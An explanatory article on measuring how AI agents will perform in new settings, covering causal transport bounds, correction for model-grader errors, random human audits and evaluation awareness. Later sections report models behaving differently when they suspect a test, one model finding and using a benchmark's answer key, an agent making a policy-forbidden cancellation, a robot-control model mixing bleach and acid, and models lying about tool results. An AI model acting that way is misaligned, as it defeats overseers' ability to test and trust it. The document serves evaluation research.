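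The search covers every compatible model, which is possible because a variable with a few values can respond to its causes in only so many ways. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, Y can always be 0, always be 1, copy X or reverse it. X itself has two possible values, so eight probabilities are enough to describe any model of the pair. The search then has four steps:

1. Give each setting its own set of probabilities.
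2. Require each source setting's probabilities to reproduce the data from that setting.
3. Require the target to share the probabilities for any mechanism that the diagram treats as the same.
4. Among all the sets that remain, find the one in which the classifier makes the most errors.

In one of Jalaldoust and colleagues' examples, a classifier that always predicts the opposite of X had an error rate of about 11% in one source setting and 6% in another. The target shared the mechanism for Y with the first setting and the mechanism for X with the second. Among targets compatible with the source data and these shared mechanisms, the classifier's highest possible error rate was 18%.

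The number of possible responses grows very quickly with the number of causes. A two-valued variable with two such causes can respond in 16 ways, and one with five can respond in more than 4 billion. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore use neural networks to represent the mechanisms. Networks for shared mechanisms have the same parameters in each setting. Software adjusts the other networks to make the classifier fail as often as possible while matching the source data. To reduce computation, it estimates whatever it can carry over exactly and searches only over the rest.

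In one simulation, results from the two source settings alone would have favored the classifier with the much higher worst-case error rate. That classifier was wrong in 1% and 4% of cases in those settings, compared with 3% and 5% for its rival. But it relied on a variable whose mechanism could change, and its error rate reached 90% in the worst compatible target. The rival relied on a signal that arose in the same way everywhere, and its worst error rate was 5%.

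Another experiment used pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Classifiers had to decide whether each digit was five or more. Colour matched the answer 90% of the time in one source setting and 80% in the other, but this pattern might not hold in the target. A classifier with standard training had a worst-case error rate of about 95%, far worse than guessing. The researchers then repeatedly searched for the worst target and retrained a classifier on examples from it. This reduced the worst-case error to about 25%, the same as for a classifier that saw only grey images. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because only it had access to the diagram.

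The researchers knew the diagram because they had coloured the digits themselves, but no clinic knows that precisely how patients turn an illness into a message. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a diagram limits their method to a narrow class of problems, and that text and images are hard to reason about causally. They also assume positivity, so their method would not solve the problem of the five-symptom messages.

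More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow these limits, but a different kind might. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which observations from one setting and experiments from another together determine the effect in a target setting where nobody could run those experiments. Similarly, the rural clinic might be able to learn what nurse review achieves by using data from a third clinic that had randomly chosen which flagged cases to send reminders about.

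### Hidden factors in text

For text, evaluators can also bound the effect of hidden factors without drawing a full diagram. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that reweighting corrects only for differences that the software can represent. It misses facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and details that disappear when software turns text into numbers. They add a penalty to the reweighted error:

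worst-case error = reweighted error + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Evaluators can use the data to calculate σ, which measures how much results vary among cases that look alike to the software, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. C_Y and C_D measure how much the hidden factors would add to predictions of the results and the weights, respectively, and ρ measures how closely those two additions are related. Evaluators cannot calculate these three from the data, so Lin and colleagues suggest comparing them with the strength of visible factors.

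The clinic can use message type for this comparison. Before staff found the five-symptom messages, σ was about 0.30 and ν about 1.26. Message type explained 12% of the variation in the city's results, and adjusting for it raised the average squared weight by 58%. If a hidden factor were equally strong and ρ were 1, the penalty would be:

√0.12 × √0.58 × 0.30 × 1.26 ≈ 0.10

The rural success rate could then be as low as 0.70. If the hidden factor were half as strong on both measures, the lower limit would be 0.75. The clinic can therefore rely on reaching 0.75 only if hidden factors are at most half as strong as message type. It can't determine from the city's data whether they are.

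### When there are no target data yet

A developer might want to know how an agent would perform in rural clinics before any clinic has shared its data. Even a valid transport formula can't be used then, because the target's share of each message type is unknown. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation that also works when no formula exists.

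The method starts with a complete causal model of the source, including its equations. The target model has the same variables and arrows, and differs only in certain known mechanisms. The method uses one map between the two models rather than a separate formula for each question. This map leaves variables with shared mechanisms unchanged and adjusts those whose mechanisms may differ, so that the result of any intervention in the source becomes the result of the same intervention in the target. If an exact map exists, it carries over all these results at once. If not, software finds the best approximate map.

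Because nobody has seen the target, users must state how far it may differ from the source. They set one limit on changes to the coefficients in the changed equations and another on changes in background conditions. The software repeatedly finds the allowed target where the map does worst, then improves the map for that target. It then returns a certified interval that contains the true value for every target within these limits.

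For example, suppose each hour of delay before a nurse acts in the city lowers a patient's recovery score by 2 points. If users allow that figure to differ elsewhere by up to 0.5 in either direction, a three-hour delay there lowers the score by 4.5 to 7.5 points. If they allow it to differ by up to 1, the range is 3 to 9. The city's data are the same in both cases, so the difference in width comes entirely from the allowed shift. The full method also adds the map's remaining error and the effect of changed background conditions.

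Felekis and colleagues calculate one interval that works for many kinds of quantity and a narrower one that works only for averages. The table shows the narrower interval's results in four tests. Larger numbers mean a larger allowed shift.

| System | Allowed shift too small | Allowed shift large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two variables, a hidden common cause and no formula | 0.2: covered one true value but missed the other (1.80, against an upper limit of 1.72) | 0.5: covered both |
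| Simulation with three variables and no target data | 0.2: covered 61% of simulated targets for one quantity and 89% for the other | 0.5: covered all |
| Simulation of lung cancer with six variables and no target data | 0.2: covered 30% | 0.5: covered all |
| Real data on tree cover and oxygen in Portland streams | 0.2: missed all four true values | 2.0: covered all four |

An interval can also become too wide to be useful. Felekis and colleagues call an interval vacuous if it is at least ten times as wide as the typical size of the quantity. In the lung cancer simulation, the general interval was vacuous at an allowed shift of 0.5, and both intervals were vacuous at 1.0. Since the narrower interval covered only 30% of targets at a shift of 0.2, few settings gave an answer that was both reliable and informative. In the stream data, the narrower interval never became vacuous, but at the largest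 allowed shift it was more than six times as wide as the quantity's typical size.

Even the threshold of ten times is far too generous for a clinic. For a success rate of 0.80, an interval would count as vacuous only if it were 8 wide, although success rates only run from 0 to 1. A clinic that requires a rate of 0.75 might need an interval a few percentage points wide. The tests therefore support the claim that the intervals contain the truth when the allowed shift is large enough, but they provide less evidence about whether the intervals would help with a decision like the clinic's.

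### What the methods need, and whether they work for agents

| Method | Inputs | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple range | Share of untested cases and success rate on the rest | None needed, since it is arithmetic |
| Lin and colleagues | Scored source texts, unscored target texts and an assumed strength for hidden factors | Language models |
| Jalaldoust and colleagues | Source data and a selection diagram | Classifiers, on simulated data and coloured digits |
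| Felekis and colleagues | A full source model with linear equations, a diagram and an allowed shift | Three simulations and one set of stream data |

None of these tests involved an agent that takes a long series of actions. The simple range still works for such an agent if evaluators score each run as a whole, because they don't have to model the steps. The two causal methods would need a diagram of the run, in which each action may depend on everything before it.

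Bounding each step separately can also give loose bounds on the whole run. Suppose a run has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and evaluators can show only that each step succeeds at least 98% of the time when the earlier ones have. The success rate for the whole run could then be anywhere from about 55% (0.98^30) to 100%.

Felekis and colleagues' method also requires linear equations, which poorly describe how an agent responds to wording. It treats the source model as exact, so the interval leaves out sampling error such as the ± 0.034 in the clinic's estimate.

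In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. The bounds are a theoretical limit on how much anyone could predict from past behaviour alone. They do not provide a procedure for clearing an agent for use in a clinic.

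### Who chooses the allowed shift

Whoever chooses the allowed shift may decide whether the agent passes. With a limit of 10 points per extra symptom, the clinic's agent reaches 0.75, but with a limit of 15 it may not. A developer that wants to sell the agent has a reason to choose a small limit, while a manager who opposes it could block almost any agent by choosing a large one.

Data don't always show how large a shift to allow. Felekis and colleagues tried to select the allowed shift by checking which value best matched ordinary observations from the target. This worked in the two-variable simulation after they had correctly told the software which way the target would differ. For the streams, it selected 0.2, which was much too small. The actual difference was 1.165, and at 0.2 the interval missed all four true values.

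They recommend basing the allowed shift on knowledge of the field and not enlarging it just to feel safe, because a larger shift makes the interval less useful. Past variation in results is one source of that knowledge. If the agent's success rate on symptom messages has differed by 15 points between clinics that already use it, a developer would struggle to justify allowing a shift of only 5 points for the next clinic.

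The developer and the clinic should agree on the figure before anyone calculates the result. The developer knows more about what confuses the agent, and the nurses know more about how their patients write. If they can't agree, the clinic has the better claim to decide, because its patients would suffer if the figure were too small.

Evaluators can also report the threshold at which their decision would change. For the five-symptom messages, they could say that the agent passes if each extra symptom lowers its success rate by less than 12 points. A nurse who hasn't followed the rest of the calculation can still dispute whether the drop is that small, and the clinic can test this in a trial run. If the agent handled only 40% of those messages correctly in the trial, the clinic would know that the allowance for extra symptoms had been too small.

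## Correcting for graders that err differently in each setting

The calculations so far have treated every recorded success or failure as correct. But a grader, the model or program that decides whether the agent succeeded, can be wrong.

A program can grade a run by itself when someone has written down the right answer in advance, as benchmark designers often do. On an airline benchmark, for example, the answer is the correct final state of the bookings database. Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that deployed services usually have no such answer to compare against. A clinic has none for tomorrow's messages, and if nurses checked every reply, the agent would save them little work. Developers therefore often have a second language model read the record of each run and return a pass or a fail. They can then grade thousands of runs at low cost, but they must also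 assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the target setting as in the source.

### The standard correction

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. Evaluators estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have also labelled. The grader's pass rate is then:

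pass rate = success rate × sensitivity + (1 − success rate) × (1 − specificity)

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and both numbers are 0.90, the grader passes 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 74% of runs. Solving the equation for the success rate gives the standard correction:

estimated success = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 0.80, which is right. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. The formula works even when an agent's success rate differs from that of the agent in the calibration set, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

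The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to success. A low J makes the correction unstable. With a J of 0.8, a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.25-point error in the estimate, but with a J of 0.1 it becomes a 10-point error.

### When the error rates change

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee worked out how wrong the correction becomes when evaluators reuse it for a different agent. They assume the grader responds to the same kind of run in the same way, whichever agent produced it. However, sensitivity and specificity are averages over many runs, so they can change if a new agent produces a different mix of runs. The clinics had the same problem when messages within a group differed between city and countryside.

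Suppose a new agent also succeeds 80% of the time, but its runs are longer, and the grader's sensitivity on them is only 0.70. It passes 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 58% of runs. An evaluator who still uses the old numbers gets (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 0.60, so the "corrected" estimate is 20 points too low. In general, for a large number of runs:

bias = [success × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − success) × (old specificity − new specificity)] ÷ old J

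In this case the bias is 0.80 × (−0.20) ÷ 0.80 = −0.20. The table adds two other agents with the same true success rate.

| Agent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate | Corrected estimate | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Longer runs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| More convincing failures | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
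| Some of each | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The estimate for the last agent is right only because two errors cancel. This agent has the same pass rate as the calibration agent, so the pass rate alone would not show that the grader had become less accurate.

Errors like these can also reverse a ranking. If another agent succeeds 70% of the time and produces runs like those in the calibration set, its estimate is 0.70, so it ranks above the better agent with the longer runs.

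The invented rural clinic requires a success rate of 75%, and its agent's true rate is 80%. A grader that marked down long conversations could lead the clinic to reject this suitable agent. The opposite error, passing incorrect responses, is more dangerous. The agent handles 60% of urgent messages correctly. If the grader's specificity on those messages were 0.50 but the clinic assumed 0.90, the corrected estimate would be 80%, and the clinic might overlook a serious weakness.

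Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably improve accuracy. If the grader is right about a certain kind of run 70% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts is right 78% of the time, but if it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

### Evidence that error rates vary

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) includes expert labels for more than 1,300 runs by agents that use websites. An earlier analysis of that data, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, reported that three model graders had sensitivities of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. When evaluators calibrated on all agents but one and applied the correction to the remaining agent, the bias ranged from −0.186 to +0.097. The analysis doesn't show that length itself causes the errors, since longer runs may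 involve harder tasks.

A grader's specificity can also vary with the agent it grades. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that one grader based on GPT-4o passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Across 15 graders, stronger agents' failures were more likely to pass (the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the share of its failures that passed averaged 0.80). For 12 of the graders, stronger agents' successes also tended to be less likely to pass, which biases the estimated success rate in the opposite direction. A developer who upgrades to a better agent therefore can't rely on the old calibration or assume that the grader's errors will favour the new agent.

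Correction can even make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The grader's J was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

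One response is to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of run, such as short bookings or long conversations about symptoms. This applies the message-type calculation to the grader's errors, but it needs a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs of 48 kinds, defined by length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the target's runs were of a kind with enough labels. With 4,800, the share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 0.077.

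When a kind of run has too few labels, evaluators can report a range, as the clinic did for messages with five symptoms. In one of the paper's examples, the range was 0.445 to 0.645 and the true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating from short runs gave 0.431, below the range.

### Auditing a random sample

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit whenever evaluators can afford one. The model grades every run by the agent in its new setting, and people check a random sample of the same runs:

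1. Software predicts whether each run succeeded, using the grader's verdict and features such as length.
2. It decides by chance whether to send each run to a person, using a probability fixed beforehand, such as 10%.
3. For each audited run, it subtracts the prediction from the person's label, and divides the difference by the probability of an audit.
4. It adds these differences to the predictions and averages over all the runs.

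Suppose that, in 1,000 runs by the agent with longer runs, the grader passes 580, of which 20 are really failures, and fails 420, of which 240 are really successes. For simplicity, the prediction here is the grader's verdict. A 10% audit would find about 2 of the wrong passes and 24 of the wrong fails. Each of these errors represents ten runs, so we can estimate 580 − 20 + 240 = 800 successes, a rate of 0.80, without knowing the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

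The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Suppose a run succeeded, but the software predicted a 0.3 chance of success. Nine times in ten nobody audits the run, and it counts as 0.3. One time in ten somebody does, and it counts as 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7.3. On average it counts as 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, the correct value for a success. The same calculation works for any prediction made without using that run's own label, so the software can learn from the audits of other runs.

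Better predictions make the estimate more precise. If the software estimates how often each verdict is right, the margin of error in this example is about ± 0.07. Human labels alone on the same 100 audited runs would give ± 0.08, so this grader adds little. If the grader's sensitivity had stayed at 0.90, the margin would have been about ± 0.06.

The paper's main test was a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Even with the exact error rates for the calibration runs, the standard correction had a bias of up to 0.245 and never recovered the full ranking of the agents in 250 repetitions. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate less than 2% of the time. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.003, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on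 real agents with live model graders.

The audit must be random. If nurses check only the replies that patients complain about, the sample will contain too many failures, and no one will know each run's chance of selection. Evaluators may audit uncertain runs more often if they fix the probabilities in advance and give every run some chance of selection, but the gain may be small. In one simulation, auditing every run with equal probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation.

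Using several graders is not a substitute for people either. In theory, the error rates of three graders can be estimated without human labels, but only if their mistakes are independent. In simulations, the average error of this method rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as the graders shared more mistakes, while the error of a 10% human audit stayed below 0.01.

### Watching the results as they arrive

A clinic that audits continuously will want to check the estimate every week, and perhaps stop when it looks decisive, but ordinary 95% intervals are designed for a single check. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 runs and recalculated the interval after every run. The ordinary interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the series.

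They use a confidence sequence instead, which works like a series of bets. For each possible success rate, such as 0.75, the software starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether the results will be higher or lower than that rate implies. If the true rate is 0.75, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The software rules out any rate whose stake is 20 or more, and the remaining rates form the interval. In the simulation, this interval contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the series. By the end, it was wider on average than the ordinary interval, so the clinic may wait longer for a clear answer.

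This guarantee holds only if the agent is frozen and the tasks are drawn independently. If the supplier updates the model, the clinic has to start a new sequence, because the old results describe a different agent. Clusters of messages, such as ten from one anxious patient or a hundred during a flu outbreak, break the independence assumption.

### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Auditing every new system requires more labels, so developers may prefer to reuse one calibration and check whether it still holds. Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes such a check. In its diagram, a system's reply leads to two measurements, a cheap grader's score and an expensive, more trusted rating. As in a selection diagram, extra arrows mark where the relationship between the two may change with the system or the environment. The calibration carries over if the rating does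 not depend on the system or environment once the prompt, reply and score are known.

An analyst normally has to assume this. Landesberg and Narayan test a weaker condition that is enough for an accurate average. They first fit a curve that predicts the trusted rating from the cheap score. The curve can also take the reply's length into account, because model graders tend to favour long replies. For each new system, they then collect about 50 to 200 trusted ratings and subtract the predicted ratings from them. If the average difference is clearly not zero, developers should recalibrate or decline to report a success level for that system.

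The main experiment used 4,961 prompts and five systems, with a calibration from one version of Llama. The calibration passed the test for an identical copy, a version with different instructions and a larger model. It failed for a system designed to give unhelpful replies, predicting scores that were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With trusted ratings for 5% of the replies, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly at one-fourteenth of the cost of rating everything, although the average across all settings was 94%. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from raw scores never did.

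The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict a better model's ratings. People may rate the same replies differently. The experiment also covered single replies, not long agent runs.

A calibration can pass the test because there were too few labels to detect a problem. For the agent with longer runs, this kind of calibration would predict a success rate of 0.69 when the true rate is 0.80. The test would detect that difference only about half the time with 50 labels, but almost always with 200. The test also checks only the average, so a calibration that is too generous on urgent messages and too harsh on routine ones could pass. The clinic would need a separate test for urgent messages.

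Whether this calibration or the standard correction is better depends on what changes between settings. In a separate experiment on people's preferences between replies, Landesberg and Narayan found that their calibration gave intervals nine times narrower than the standard correction did. But when the share of positive cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the calibration and test data, their estimate was off by 0.14, while the standard correction stayed accurate. If the agent fails more often in the rural clinic but the grader's error rates stay the same, the standard correction is safer.

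### When graders disagree

Im's study of customer-service agents on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench shows how much the choice of grader matters. Im graded 2,160 runs both with the benchmark's own database comparison and with a model that read the conversation. The model gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the database comparison failed.

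In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The model grader passed the run. Two people labelled a sample of 120 runs and found 11 with forbidden changes like this one. The table compares the graders on that sample. The simple rule checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one.

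| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database comparison | 0 | 9 |

With the policy document, the stronger model was so strict that it marked most of the correct runs as failures. The simple rule also caught all 11 forbidden changes, and it failed only 2 of the correct runs. But it can't check whether a change was the right one, and it missed 25 runs where the agent made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time. The clinic could write a similar rule for bookings, but such a rule would help little with urgent messages, because someone would first have to decide whether each message called for an alert.

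The standard correction could not produce a usable estimate from the smaller model's verdicts. Im estimates that, across all 2,160 runs, the model wrongly passed 39.9% and wrongly failed 1.8%, while people would have judged about 57% successful. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 8%, so J is about 0.04. A 1-point error in the measured pass rate would therefore change the corrected estimate by more than 20 points.

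Grading programs that compare databases can also fail. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined 4,320 runs on the earlier τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function loaded the correct solution into the database and left it there. Chen's own test software scored each run again after the session, so it often compared the correct solution with itself. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, enough to change which agent ranked first. Running a few deliberately failed cases through a grader takes little effort and can catch this kind of fault.

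Human labels also need checking, because they serve as the ground truth in a random audit. Im's two annotators initially agreed in 84% of runs on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed the policy. After they met to settle the criterion and labelled the runs again, agreement on policy rose to 74%. Before an audit begins, the clinic's nurses should agree on what counts as a correct reply. Two of them should also label some of the same runs independently to measure how often they still differ.

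## Making tests resemble deployment

Even a perfect grader can only judge what the agent did during the test, and the agent may behave differently in real use. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. The questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, were so specific that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred they came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Ordinary users' questions have no answer key, so the model's score on those items was poor evidence of how well it does research.

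### Why reweighting doesn't help

A fixed agent has the same response function in testing and deployment even if it recognises tests, because the signs of a test are part of its input. But evaluators who sort messages into routine, ambiguous and urgent don't record those signs. A selection diagram that contains only the message type therefore needs an S node pointing to the agent's actions, since the agent may treat an urgent message differently in a test.

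Suppose the city clinic in the invented example ran its tests on patient records with names like "Test Patient 1" and "Test Patient 2". The agent handled 60% of urgent messages correctly in those tests, but handles only 50% correctly when they come from real patients. Its rural success rate is then 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.77. Reweighting the test results gives 0.80, because it changes how much the urgent messages count but still uses the 60% success rate from the tests.

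Adding the test names to the diagram as another variable wouldn't solve the problem, because every city test had such a name and no real message will. The tests therefore contain no cases like those in the target. The clinic had the same difficulty with the five-symptom messages, but here it affects every message.

Running more tests can't reveal the gap either. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves safely in every test and never in real use, while the other behaves safely half the time in both. If a score averages equal numbers of test-like and deployment-like cases, both models get 0.5. Evaluators can tell them apart only by reporting the two kinds of case separately.

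### Whether models act on what they recognise

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while it was working. Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats the resulting figure as a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

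Even this lower bound can be high. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned tests so often.

Whether an agent recognizes a test matters to a clinic only if it changes what the agent does, and some experiments have found that it does. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model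 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the request seems to have no real consequences.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models, which either answered questions about a robot or controlled it step by step, mostly in a simulator. Each task combined an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard, such as a request to make a buffer solution from two bottles that turned out to contain bleach and acid. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the hazardous single-answer episodes and 6% of the step-by-step ones. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

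For all three open-weight models, episodes with suspicion were unsafe less often than those without. For DeepSeek, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. Alt warns that if this pattern holds more widely, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in deployment.

However, Alt found that recognition did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek's reasoning described the scene as a simulated evaluation and concluded that the evaluator probably wanted the liquids mixed. The model then poured the bleach into the acid. The difference between 24% and 39% may also have arisen because suspicion was more common in single-answer episodes, where the six models acted unsafely less often anyway (21%, compared with 43% in step-by-step control).

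### Which claims a test can still support

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in deployment-like conditions. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims the rate in deployment will be at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

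The effect on a claim depends on its form. The table applies their four categories to the clinic agent.

| Claim | Category | What remains justified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can recognise a textbook description of a heart attack | Stable | The claim holds for the conditions tested |
| The agent handles 80% of rural messages correctly | Degraded | The test narrows the plausible range but doesn't support a single figure |
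| The agent gives unsafe reassurance in at most 10% of cases | Inverted, if tests suppress this behaviour enough | Only the rate in tests |
| Any claim for which nobody can measure the differential | Undetermined | A weaker claim, until someone collects better evidence |

If evaluators know that their tests make unsafe reassurance more likely than real use does, they can also treat the rate in tests as an upper bound on the rate in real use.

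Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating the differential with an audit called TRACE. Auditors write down the exact claim, then run the same tasks on the same version of the model in test-like and deployment-like conditions. They remove suspected cues one at a time to see which change the result. Finally, they restate the claim to match the evidence. The grader has to apply the same standard in both conditions, or its errors could look like a change in the agent.

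The clinic could run 100 urgent messages under "Test Patient" names and again under ordinary ones. If it treats the two runs as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so a drop from 60% to 50% could be due to chance. The clinic would need several hundred messages to be confident that a drop of that size was real.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the audit only to published incidents and have made no new measurements. The audit also requires a test condition close to real use, which is difficult to build.

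### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

The UK AI Security Institute tried to build a realistic test of whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of cues that a model is being tested. Environment cues come from the model's surroundings, such as a tool that returns implausible output, while task cues come from what someone asks the model to do.

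In the institute's tests, a second model simulated the user and the tools. To isolate the cues from this simulated environment, the researchers ran ordinary tasks in it. They got these tasks by taking logs of their own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code and using a model to summarise each session as a task. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

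The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and they often referred in their reasoning to the sensitive situations and high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found something similar in open-weight models, whose awareness of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

Developers can remove environment cues. For example, the clinic could replace its "Test Patient" names with realistic ones and fill the test calendar with ordinary appointments. Task cues are harder to remove because the task is what evaluators want to test. But Souly and colleagues argue that these cues are less of a problem if the same tasks are equally common in deployment, because the model would then be just as suspicious there. A message describing a heart attack may look like a test, but real patients also send such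 messages.

Task order can also lead a model to suspect a test. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first. Similarly, a clinic agent might treat 20 consecutive emergencies in one session differently from a single emergency among routine bookings.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. They caution that their tests could miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. These models date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable ones to recognise the scenarios more easily.

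### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid most of these cues by starting from conversations that really happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep the conversation up to each sampled message and discard the rest.
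2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grader, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to false statements about what a tool had returned. The table shows two of the best and two of the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

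| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with the rates later observed across three releases. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser as a calculator, which was too low by a factor of 21.

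When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of content that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 such cases, and the existing tests were right in 7. The existing tests use difficult prompts that had caused problems before.

The forecasts did less well against the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most between the two models, the forecasts were closer for eight. Replay therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which developers can't know in advance. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the release because they had improved the simulation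 in the meantime, but they did so before looking at the outcomes.

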